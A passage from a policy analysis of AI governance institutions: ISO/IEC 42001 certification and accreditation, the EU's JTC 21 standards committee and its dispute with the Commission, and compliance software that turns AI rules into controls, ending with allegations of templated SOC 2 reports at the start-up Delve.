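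The audits are also short. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives 17.5 auditor days for a company with 126 to 175 people working on AI in several roles. METR took more than 130 working days to assess one question at Anthropic, how fast its models were improving. Anthropic is too large for Sensiba's table and would need an audit longer than 17.5 days, but that audit would still be a different kind of examination from METR's.

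### How a company gets a certificate

Certifiers check the companies, and accreditors check the certifiers using two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, including those for quality and information security. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 and sells the 31-page document for 159 Swiss francs.

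The accreditor is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and UKAS in Britain. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the AI document among its requirements. NABCB's checklist prints the AI requirements in red among the general ones, which shows how much the two documents overlap. Most of the entries are general, and many of the red ones concern what auditors must know.

A certifier audits a new client in two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the client's documents to see how it has designed its system and whether it is ready. In stage 2, they use interviews, observation and records to check whether people do what the documents describe. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years and for recertification in the third.

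Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier about any records, source code or data it wants to withhold. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without them, it can't go ahead until the client grants access. The certifier seems to be in a stronger position than METR was at OpenAI, where the company decided what the researchers could examine. However, the certifier decides what counts as adequate, and it isn't paid if the audit doesn't happen.

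A certifier may not carry out internal audits for its certification clients or advise them on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Consultants probably gain more than certifiers when a standard changes, partly because these rules let certifiers charge only for audits and general courses.

The last link in the chain is the training companies, which sell courses in auditing and the exams that go with them. An auditor needs 24 hours of such training, a university-level education, at least four years of work in IT or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and some experience of other management audits. In August 2026 UKAS accredited the certificates that PECB (2026) awards to people who audit or set up AI management systems, and TRECCERT has similar recognition from ANAB.

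Some organisations have several roles in this chain. Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, also sells certification. BSI publishes standards, sells certification, and convened British experts who contributed to the rules for certifiers (BSI, 2025). When those rules came out, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Accredited certifiers such as BSI would offer protection from them. The warning may well be justified, but it also fits George Stigler's argument that established firms favour barriers to entry.

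### How many certificates and certifiers there are

The 2024 edition of ISO's annual survey, the obvious source for the number of certificates, covers sixteen standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, according to Global STD's summary. In October 2025, the database IAF CertSearch (2025) offered survey results only up to 2024.

NovelVista, a training company, gives a figure of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. It attributes the figure to "industry compilations" and notes that ISO keeps no official worldwide count. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number below 500 in early 2026. The two figures may share a source, and both companies do business connected with the standard. A few hundred is still the best available estimate. The true number would be higher if the estimate missed many certificates from unaccredited certifiers, which no accreditor tracks.

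ISO/IEC 27001 had almost 97,000 certificates in 2024, roughly 280 for every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. BSI (2026) reports that 26 percent of organisations say they are taking steps to align with the AI standard, but evidently very few of them have paid for an audit.

Accreditors' registers are not much help either. Tesseract Academy's *ISO 42001 assurance gap* describes a search of UKAS's public register of 2,921 accredited organisations. The search found no mention of 42001, although BSI (2025) had announced nine months earlier that UKAS had accredited it for the standard.

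Announcements and press reports identify at least ten accredited certifiers. ANAB has accredited Schellman, Sensiba, BSI, DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026) and Perry Johnson Registrars. UKAS has accredited BSI, LRQA and ISOQAR, whose approval Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported. Italy's accreditor has approved Bureau Veritas, according to the company's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026). The tenth, the Australian company A Good Certification Group, is one of four that the joint accreditor of Australia and New Zealand has approved, according to Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026).

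The true total is probably two or three dozen. Soon after ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, ANSI counted fifteen certifiers that had applied at ANAB alone. By September 2026, ANAB's list of pending applicants included four for ISO/IEC 42001 and twelve for ISO/IEC 27001, so certifiers are not abandoning the older standard for the new one.

### What each link would lose under another rule

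How much these organisations would lose depends on what replaced the standard. The table assumes that governments and customers switched to an AI management standard written by another body.

| Link in the chain | Lost | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and national standards bodies | Sales of the current text | Committees, experts, sales of other standards |
| Accreditors | Procedures for assessing AI certifiers | Assessors, other schemes, international recognition |
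| Certifiers | The AI part of their accreditation | Auditors, clients, general accreditation |
| Trainers | Course material, exams, the AI part of their accreditation | Teachers, exam systems, other courses |
| Certified companies | The certificate and its value in sales | Most policies, risk registers and trained staff |

Much of the right-hand column exists because ISO's management standards share a structure. Manimbo and Sigman note that the main clauses of the AI standard align closely with those for information security and privacy, so a company can often adapt an existing risk process or internal audit programme. Certifiers can also combine the audits. ANAB makes new certifiers start with the general requirements and then add individual standards, so a certifier that loses one standard keeps its standing under the general requirements.

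The rules for lead auditors provide better evidence, because a committee had to decide how far experience in one field counts in another. A lead auditor must normally have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year the rules came out, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits will do instead. The committee evidently thought the work similar enough for an experienced security auditor to lead an AI audit. It may also have had little choice, since BSI describes a shortage of qualified auditors. When the exception ends, experience with ISO/IEC 42001 will be worth more to auditors, and they will have more to lose if it is replaced.

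Less would carry over if a government tested AI models itself. An auditor who can check that a company keeps its risk register up to date may not be able to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so certifiers would have little to offer the new system. But their auditors could go back to information security, where there is far more work, so their skills are not very specific in Williamson's sense.

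Trainers and the people who pay them are more exposed. The ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor qualification is named after the standard, and someone who took it to enter the field may have no security practice to return to. But each of these people has only a small stake, so by Olson's argument they would probably struggle to organise unless a professional body did it for them.

### Whether the sunk investment is large

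The published fees are modest. UKAS's *Accreditation costs* gives the example of a certifier with offices abroad and no existing accreditation that applies to certify quality and environmental management. At 2026–27 prices, it would pay £35,337 for the initial assessment and about £24,450 a year afterwards. A certifier that UKAS already accredits for information security would presumably pay much less to add AI.

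The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies Fee Schedule* (2018) is old, but it gives some idea of what adding a standard costs. It lists S$1,000 to apply for each programme, S$1,000 for each day of an assessor's time and S$2,000 a year. The council also collected S$75 for every certificate, so an accreditor can have a small financial stake in how many certificates are issued.

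If thirty certifiers each paid UKAS's full initial fee and gave ten auditors the required 24 hours of training, they would together have invested roughly £2.2 million, or about £73,000 each. This counts each auditor's three days of training as £3,750 in lost earnings, using the £1,250 a day that IT Governance gives for security audits. It leaves out course fees and the time spent writing procedures, but even five times as much would be only £11 million, spread across firms that mostly have other business. By comparison, Accenture's planned investment in embedded evaluation averages close to $4 million a week.

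Certifiers' income from this work is also small, enough to support a few auditors at each firm but hardly enough to pay for a lobbying campaign. Sensiba's table starts at 3.5 auditor days for a team of up to ten people who use AI. If 350 clients needed an average of ten days each at the same daily rate, certifiers would have earned about £4.4 million from initial audits so far, or some £150,000 per certifier. Annual surveillance audits add to this.

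Certified companies have probably spent more than the certifiers, because they had to write the policies, assess the systems and collect the evidence. They would be annoyed to start again, and those that had just paid for a certificate might complain loudly. But much of that work would help them comply with almost any rule that required companies to identify who was responsible for AI and what could go wrong.

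Replacing the standard in 2026 would cost its certifiers very little, but a decade of rapid growth could change that. If the standard became as common as ISO/IEC 27001, with 97,000 certificates, the same calculation gives £1.2 billion for the initial audits alone, and the certifiers would have hired and trained thousands of people to do them.

### Frontier developers that hold certificates

At least three large developers list the standard among their credentials. Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate from Schellman in January 2025. Anthropic still listed it on a page about its commercial products in mid-2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also includes it. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* displays a certification badge and states that the company has a management system under the standard for its consumer and business products and models.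 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gained a certificate for four named services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Two of those services, which turn scanned documents and speech into text, have little to do with the risks in a frontier safety framework.

Anthropic presented the certificate as an addition to its existing work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company rewrote the policy several times in 2026 and kept listing the certificate, which is limited evidence that one does not depend on the other. There is no sign that Schellman objected to the changes, and it had no obvious reason to, since Anthropic still needed a management system and had to have it audited.

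ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would remain valid if California repealed SB 53 or replaced company-written frameworks with licences. Certifiers' and trainers' investment in the standard therefore gives them almost no reason to defend capability thresholds.

Certifiers do have a reason to get the standard into law. Manimbo and Sigman wrote in February 2026 that Colorado's AI Act recognised adherence to ISO/IEC 42001 as a potential safe harbour, or legal defence, for companies. ISMS.online calls the standard the leading candidate for demonstrating compliance with the EU's AI Act, although the European Commission has found that it does not satisfy the act. If a legislature wrote the standard into a statute, certifiers would have a legal privilege to protect in addition to their business of selling certification.

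A frontier developer could already cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it describes, as SB 53 requires, how it incorporates outside standards. Certifiers might then support any frontier law under which a company writes its own policies and an outsider checks that it follows them, because they already sell that kind of check. They would like government testing much less. They would therefore support the current template's use of company-written policies and outside checks, but not its thresholds, and could be just as happy with a redesign that kept those checks.

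Their position could change if ISO changed the standard. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so its AI committee should review ISO/IEC 42001 by about the end of 2028. If the committee added capability thresholds for developers of advanced models, either to that standard or in a companion one, certifiers would have to learn to audit thresholds and would start to earn money from doing so.

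## Who writes Europe's AI standards and what they can block

Large technology companies pushed for European law to give ISO/IEC 42001 the legal privilege that its certifiers lack, but the European Commission refused. The dispute took place in a committee called JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three official standards organisations, set it up in 2021 to write AI standards. Its members can settle many questions themselves, but the Commission can overrule them at the end.

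### How a legal duty becomes a standard

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, among other things, representative data and human oversight, and leaves the details to standards. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, lists some of the questions the Act leaves open, such as how much bias a system may have.

The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. It sent the request for AI in May 2023 and revised it in 2025. Experts in JTC 21's five working groups then write a draft by consensus. In a public enquiry, national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN collect comments on the draft and vote on it. The working group deals with the comments, and the national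 bodies normally vote again. Commission officials then check the text against the law and decide whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Citation creates the presumption of conformity. Member states and the European Parliament can object after the citation, and the Commission can withdraw it.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act requires human oversight of such a system, and JTC 21 is drafting a standard on oversight, logging and transparency. If the final version required that recruiters can see the reasons for a ranking and change it, the company could add those two features and authorities would presume that it had met the oversight requirement. A different committee might have required a second recruiter to review every rejection, at far greater cost, and the legislature would not have voted on either version.

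Experts argue in the working groups, but only national delegations vote. Trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses each have an organisation with a right to take part but no vote. The EU pays these four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and warn experts about drafts the Commission would reject, but don't write any of the text.

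### The same experts in two committees

Much of the drafting happens outside Europe. SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international standards that meet European requirements. According to a 2023 report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, 35 percent of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81 percent of CENELEC's came from the IEC. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones.

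Many corporate experts belong to both the international committee, SC 42, and the European one, JTC 21. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and then edited the same item in JTC 21. Civil society groups find it harder to follow a text from one committee to the other, because their right to take part in European standards work does not extend to ISO. A company that helps write an international standard therefore has a good chance of seeing it become a European one, with people it already knows handling the text.

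### Neither committee is writing a frontier safety framework

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have the Code of Practice instead. An expert from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code was a "standards-light" stop-gap and that they expected harmonised standards to follow. The AI Act allows for such standards, so the Commission could eventually ask JTC 21 to standardise parts of the frontier template.

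JTC 21 could not easily have started a new project on its own initiative. In September 2025, the technical board that oversees the committee postponed all new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The same issue lists dozens of SC 42 projects chosen for their interest to civil society, and none is a standard for frontier safety frameworks. The closest are guidance on the risks of generative AI, a reporting format for AI incidents, and a specification for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A red-teaming standard would probably influence how evaluators run some tests, but it would not determine which results should stop a release.

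The fights over JTC 21 are therefore evidence about how standards committees behave, and only indirectly about who would defend capability thresholds.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing other attendees' names or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people identified as members, either by themselves or by others. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the 143.

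The search missed at least a quarter of the registered experts, since the Commission knew of more than 200. It was probably also more likely to find consultants than civil servants, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant has little to gain from it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions membership online.

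In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission agreed with the campaigners that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a natural feature of technical work. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025.

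The full results are on a members' platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how the questionnaire defined "independent", both of which affect how to read the results. If 110 of 200 experts worked for companies and consultancies, and 40 percent of them answered compared with 60 percent of the other 90, those 90 would account for 55 percent of the replies. Such a difference in response rates is quite plausible, because the questionnaire came from an ETUC-led task group on inclusiveness, and people who care about inclusiveness were probably keener to reply.

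The two sources could also disagree because of how they define the groups, even if they counted the same people. Corporate Europe Observatory placed 65 of its 143 people outside companies and consultancies. If all 65 counted towards the Commission's groups and just seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, those groups would have 72 members, a narrow majority.

National committees are better evidence, since the committees decide how each country votes and a few publish their membership lists. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee came from industry. Industry also had more than half the seats in France and in Britain, where two of the 89 members came from civil society. Business probably has a majority on the committees that decide the votes, whatever the balance in the working groups.

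Members also differ in influence, which headcounts don't measure. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert recalled that people from seven countries supported the same point, and it then emerged that "they all have the same line manager". However, Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and that role may give it more influence than several ordinary members combined.

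The compliance trades are a minority on JTC 21, where AI companies have a much bigger voice. Consultants made up about one in six of the people Corporate Europe Observatory identified, including several from Deloitte and Ernst & Young. Two of the people it counted as corporate were from the certifier DEKRA. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, and insiders alleged that technology companies pay some of them to attend in countries where the companies have no office. Where that happens, the consultant's vote of support is really the company's.

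### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to make JTC 21 follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which would mean publishing members' employers, consultants' clients and meeting minutes.

The Commission resisted most of this. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so a 2024 court ruling that gave the public access to finished harmonised standards did not extend to drafts or minutes. It also argued that publishing these would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On conflicts of interest, it said that the expert-group rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a reasonable objection to banning people with an interest, but it doesn't apply to disclosing who they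 are.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press the bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

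The campaigners therefore received encouragement for their cause but no order. Unless CEN and CENELEC change their practice, outsiders will still struggle to tell whether an objection to a future standard came from a certifier, a developer or a consultant working for one of them.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was already available and described something similar. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it. Companies that operate worldwide would save money if one management system satisfied every regulator.

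The Commission objected that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company expects its hiring software to unfairly reject some qualified older applicants, leading to €50,000 a year in legal claims. If fixing the software would cost €200,000, a manager who considers only the risk to the company might decide not to fix it. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them sues.

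The standard is also a poor fit for the AI Act. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, said that it deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. This difference matters because a well-run company can still sell a harmful product.

JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest from scratch. This produced a separate draft standard, prEN 18286, which the working group unanimously agreed on in October 2025. ETUC's December newsletter reports that the draft went to public enquiry before any other standard the Commission had requested. National bodies were also considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, but this would not satisfy Article 17.

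The standard's supporters lost by the outcome test. They had written the text, knew the committee and included some of the richest companies in the world, but they could not make the Commission accept it. Developers and certifiers both stood to gain from the standard, so this defeat is stronger evidence against entrenchment than a defeat for certifiers alone would have been. However, there is no sign that certifiers themselves campaigned for the standard.

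But nobody had much to lose yet. ISO/IEC 42001 was new and few companies held a certificate, so the Commission was refusing to create a privilege rather than taking one away. Certifiers would have fought harder if thousands of European companies had already relied on the certificate to comply with the law. The defeat was also mild for certifiers, because their clients can still buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for commercial reasons, and auditors who know that standard will recognise the parts of it that JTC 21 kept in the new one.

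According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the supporters' argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

### How late standards helped to postpone the law

The Commission wanted the AI standards in 2025, about two years after its first request in May 2023. But European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that pace, the AI standards would arrive in May 2029.

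Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. The risk management group had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The cybersecurity group had to thoroughly rewrite its draft after the Commission found the draft did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

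In October 2025, the two organisations agreed on a package of measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. If national bodies approved a draft in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the second vote, which removed an opportunity to block a standard. But the package also gave insiders more control, because small groups of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Some other experts objected, and the chair wrote a plan to take account of their concerns.

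A month later the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, so that companies would not have to comply before they knew how. A link like this lets a slow committee delay a law that it has no power to amend. The duties now have fixed dates instead, and most have moved sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

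The late standards gave the Commission a good reason to postpone, but the Commission was also trying to reduce the burden on business generally and might have offered some relief anyway. People also disagree about why the standards were late. Commission officials mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the work because they preferred international standards. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with that suspicion, but also with an honest disagreement about whether to write a new standard when one already existed. The main cause of the delay may have been an unrealistic deadline.

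Certifiers and consultants are unlikely to have caused the delay, since it left those who had prepared early waiting for clients. The companies that have to comply gained the most from it, and they are also the largest group on the committee.

The frontier rules did not have to wait for JTC 21 because the Code of Practice took the place of a harmonised standard. If the EU redesigned those rules and relied on independent experts again, a standards committee would have no opportunity to delay them. If it asked JTC 21 to supply the details, the old design might stay in place for several years only because its replacement was unfinished.

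### What certifiers gained from the AI Act

Certifiers and the companies they check had opposite interests on whether EU law should require every provider of a high-risk AI system to hire an outside assessor. Members of TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, would have earned far more under such a requirement. The law instead lets most providers assess their own systems, which Corporate Europe Observatory calls an important win for industry lobbyists.

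This is the kind of case required for the outcome test, and legislators chose the option that suited the companies. Their choice doesn't show that certifiers lobbied hard and lost, since legislators may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of qualified assessors. But certifiers with real power over the law would hardly have accepted so little of the work.

The Act did give certifiers some work. Under Article 43, AI in products that already needed an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, still needs one. Providers of biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces, may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can issue itself. If neither exists when the duties begin, all of these providers will need an outside assessor.

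Certifiers could therefore profit from a missing standard in biometrics, though they would have to assess each system without an agreed standard. In other areas, a late standard only delays their business. JTC 21 is also writing a standard on conformity assessment, which could affect how much work an assessment involves but not which systems need one. To change which systems need an assessment, certifiers would have to persuade legislators to amend the Act.

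### The proposal to speed up standards

The Commission proposed new rules for the whole standards system on 6 October 2026. It wants to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines, and clarify when it can use common specifications as a back-up. It would also accept technical specifications from outside the official bodies more widely, under certain conditions, and let other standards organisations contribute.

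Common specifications, which the AI Act already allows the Commission to write, would do the most to weaken a committee that wanted to block a redesign, because its members could no longer assume that the Commission would wait for them. In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any for AI, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable, because its officials would need much of the technical knowledge that JTC 21's members have, and companies might be slower to accept rules they had not helped to write. A clearer power to write specifications would still give the Commission a more credible threat, even if it never used that power.

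CEN and CENELEC receive the Commission's requests for AI standards, and their national members sell the resulting standards. If the Commission could also accept specifications written elsewhere, CEN and CENELEC would face competition and could lose some of their influence, and their members could lose some sales. The emergency measures they took in 2025 show that they can work faster under pressure, which gives them an argument for reforming the existing system from within.

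Groups that take part in standard-setting have reacted mildly to the proposal. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, supports its aims but asks for stronger representation of small firms. One of those partners, SMEunited, also sponsored EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which warns that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. Small Business Standards has a position to protect, since it chairs one of JTC 21's most important working groups and receives EU money for its work. But it has asked for a bigger role in the new system and has not tried to keep the old one.

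Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, and they are unlikely to finish in time to help with standards that companies need by December 2027. The proposal could matter more for frontier AI. If the Commission could accept an outside specification for frontier models, the standards that OpenAI plans to develop with its main competitors would be an obvious candidate, and the developers would have less need to persuade JTC 21.

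## Compliance software that builds AI rules into products

When JTC 21 finishes a standard, companies will have to turn it into tasks for particular employees, and many will use GRC software to do it. The vendor interprets the rule once and sells that interpretation to every customer. If customers build their records and routines around it, the software could make the rule harder to replace. But it could also make replacement easier, because the vendor can update the product for everyone at once.

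### How a rule becomes a list of tasks

The vendor or the customer first breaks the rule into controls, each small enough for one person to carry out and another to check. AlleyWatch's *Leela Raises $4.6M to Build an Automated Compliance Workforce for Regulated Companies* (2026) reports that Leela, a start-up serving financial technology companies, turned one customer's 40 policies into 262 obligations.

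Each control then gets an owner, a schedule and a kind of evidence. Suppose a bank's policy is that people who leave lose access to customer data. The control might require the IT department to close a leaver's account within one working day. The software compares the bank's personnel records with its login system every night, stores the result, and emails the head of IT if an account is still open. This can be an improvement on older methods. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants can now draw evidence directly from a client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets.

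Finally, the vendor maps each control to every rule it helps to satisfy, so the customer needs to collect the evidence only once. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) does this for intelligent transport systems and describes a general move in companies' AI governance towards one compact set of controls that serves several frameworks.

### One incident under three rules

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) maps incident reporting to ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The NIST framework is voluntary and groups its advice under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

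Suppose a company sells credit-scoring software, and an update makes it unlawfully reject applicants from one ethnic group. The company has a single control for incidents. Staff log the problem the same day, the head of risk decides within two days whether it is serious, and the legal team reports serious cases to the authorities within 15 days, the AI Act's usual limit.

| Rule | What it calls for | Evidence from the shared record |
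|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, Clauses 9 and 10 | Check how the management system performs and correct failures | The correction, and a later check that it worked |
| NIST framework, Manage | Respond to risks and keep track of them | The log, with dates and decisions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents | The dated report to the authority |

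The three rules overlap enough for one record to be useful, but they don't require the same thing. Only one of them is law, and it requires the company to tell the authority about the problem. A company could log the problem, fix it and satisfy its ISO auditor without doing so. If the software marks the control as complete once someone closes the log entry, the dashboard will show that the company has met all three rules even though it has broken the law.

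Dhiman warns that most published mappings make the rules look interchangeable because they are tables that match clauses with articles. But ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations and the EU AI Act with products, so a company with four credit-scoring products might need one procedure for the standard and four sets of records for the law. The standard and the Act can also lead to different judgments about risk. Credit scoring is high-risk under the Act because it is on a list, even if the company's own measurements suggest that little could go wrong. Dhiman recommends recording both judgments and not letting the favourable one replace the other.

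### Which products cover AI rules

Some vendors use AI to help companies comply with older rules, while others help companies comply with rules about AI. Leela and Comp AI do the former. Comp AI sells security compliance and raised $34 million in September, as Dina (2026) reported in *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance*. The best-known vendors also started in security. Vanta, which automates security monitoring, has more than 1,000 employees, and investors valued it at $4.15 billion in 2025. That valuation is far more than certifiers have put into ISO/IEC 42001, but very little of it can depend on the design of any AI rule.

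The Unified Control Framework from Credo AI, which specialises in AI governance, links 50 risk scenarios to 42 controls and comes with guidance on tools. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a paper on who has authority to make decisions in organisations, describes it as the most operationally mature work of its kind known to the paper's author. The research firm Forrester has a similar set of controls called AEGIS, which *UGAF-ITS* describes as based on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, with partial coverage of the EU's AI Act.

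These are mainly enterprise rules. Dhiman sorts the shared duties into eight domains, one of which covers general-purpose models together with suppliers and other third parties. Dhiman also concedes that frontier AI is advancing faster than all three sets of rules.

Some parts of SB 53 would fit easily into the usual format of compliance software, including annual reviews, publication dates and the names of the people who approve a framework. The duty to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk would fit badly, because software can confirm that a document exists but not that its reasoning is good.

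The bigger obstacle is the small number of customers. If an update costs a vendor 200,000, as in the earlier invented example, fifteen frontier developers would pay about 13,000 each, while 5,000 ordinary companies would pay 40 each. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but its own engineers could also build the tool. A vendor might still want the business for prestige, or to be ready if the laws spread to smaller developers. For now, though, GRC vendors have little commercial reason to defend capability thresholds.

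### How much a single update saves

Small rule changes are easy to make in software. When the EU postponed most of its high-risk duties, a vendor with a register like Dhiman's needed to change little more than a date. To make such updates easier, Dhiman keeps controls and evidence in separate layers and links each control to its source clauses, so that someone can quickly find what an amendment affects.

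Credo AI validated its 42 controls against Colorado's AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026. The links between the controls and the old statute lost most of their value, but many of the controls are probably still useful. A company that tests its software for bias, for instance, has reasons to continue whatever Colorado does.

The vendor's update is only part of the cost, however. Suppose a redesign makes each of the vendor's 5,000 customers spend 20 hours collecting new evidence and retraining staff, at 50 an hour. Together they spend 5 million, 25 times the vendor's 200,000. The software saves them from interpreting the new rule separately, but each company still has to do the new work.

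The amount of old work that could be reused would vary by control. If California replaced company-written safety frameworks with licences, the licensing authority would presumably still want incident reports, so a developer could keep that control and its records. But records showing that the board had approved the company's own thresholds might be useless. A vendor whose controls are mostly general therefore has less to lose from a redesign of the rules than one whose controls closely follow a particular law.

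The claimed savings deserve little weight for now, because Dhiman has not tested the taxonomy in the field and leaves measuring how much duplicated work it removes to future research.

An update may also be cheap because it changes little in practice. Dhiman calls the eight domains "regulation-stable", meaning that they should stay the same when particular rules change. This works if a new rule resembles the old one, but if it doesn't, the vendor will be tempted to link the new article to an existing control, and customers may go on doing what they did before. A legislature could replace the statute and find that thousands of companies had only relabeled a task.

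### Duties that do not fit a checklist

A control works best when software can check whether someone has carried it out. Software can check whether an account was open on Tuesday, but not whether a loan officer would overrule a bad recommendation from a credit-scoring system, although human oversight under the AI Act depends on this. A vendor might reduce the duty to a box that the officer ticks after reviewing each recommendation. The software would then record full compliance even if the officer ticked 200 boxes a day without reading anything.

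*The Authority Resolution Framework* makes a similar point about Credo AI's controls. A company can map a control to the right regulation and name the right person to carry it out, but that person may never do so. Checking whether they do is outside the scope of Credo AI's framework, as its creators acknowledge.

Vendors can also speed up the process Lauren Edelman described, in which one interpretation of a vague duty spreads between employers until judges accept it. A vendor with 5,000 customers could spread its interpretation with a single software release. If regulators saw the same tick-box everywhere, they might reasonably assume it was normal practice.

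Accountants say something similar has happened with their SOC 2 reports on companies' data controls. Dozens of vendors now sell tools for preparing these reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Since most vendors can't sign the reports, some refer their customers to a network of accountants who can. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said some of the resulting reports are so alike that any five would differ only in the client's logo.

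O'Brien's firm competes with the accountants who sign those reports, and several other critics quoted in the article also work for firms under pressure to cut their fees. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 cheaper and easier to obtain, which helps small companies whose customers demand a report.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the compliance start-up Delve of selling fake compliance. In a piece titled *Delve*, DeepDelver claimed to have been a customer and described pre-filled forms that needed little more than a click on "save". Delve had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase.

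The more serious claims concern the auditors. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that audit conclusions were written before the audit period ended. The reports also allegedly described controls as effective when evidence on access reviews, logging or incident response tests was missing. DeepDelver said most customers ended up with a small group of audit firms.

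The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet of client reports. Nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors, appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports, which cover how controls worked over a period of time, had the same conclusion with the same missing word.

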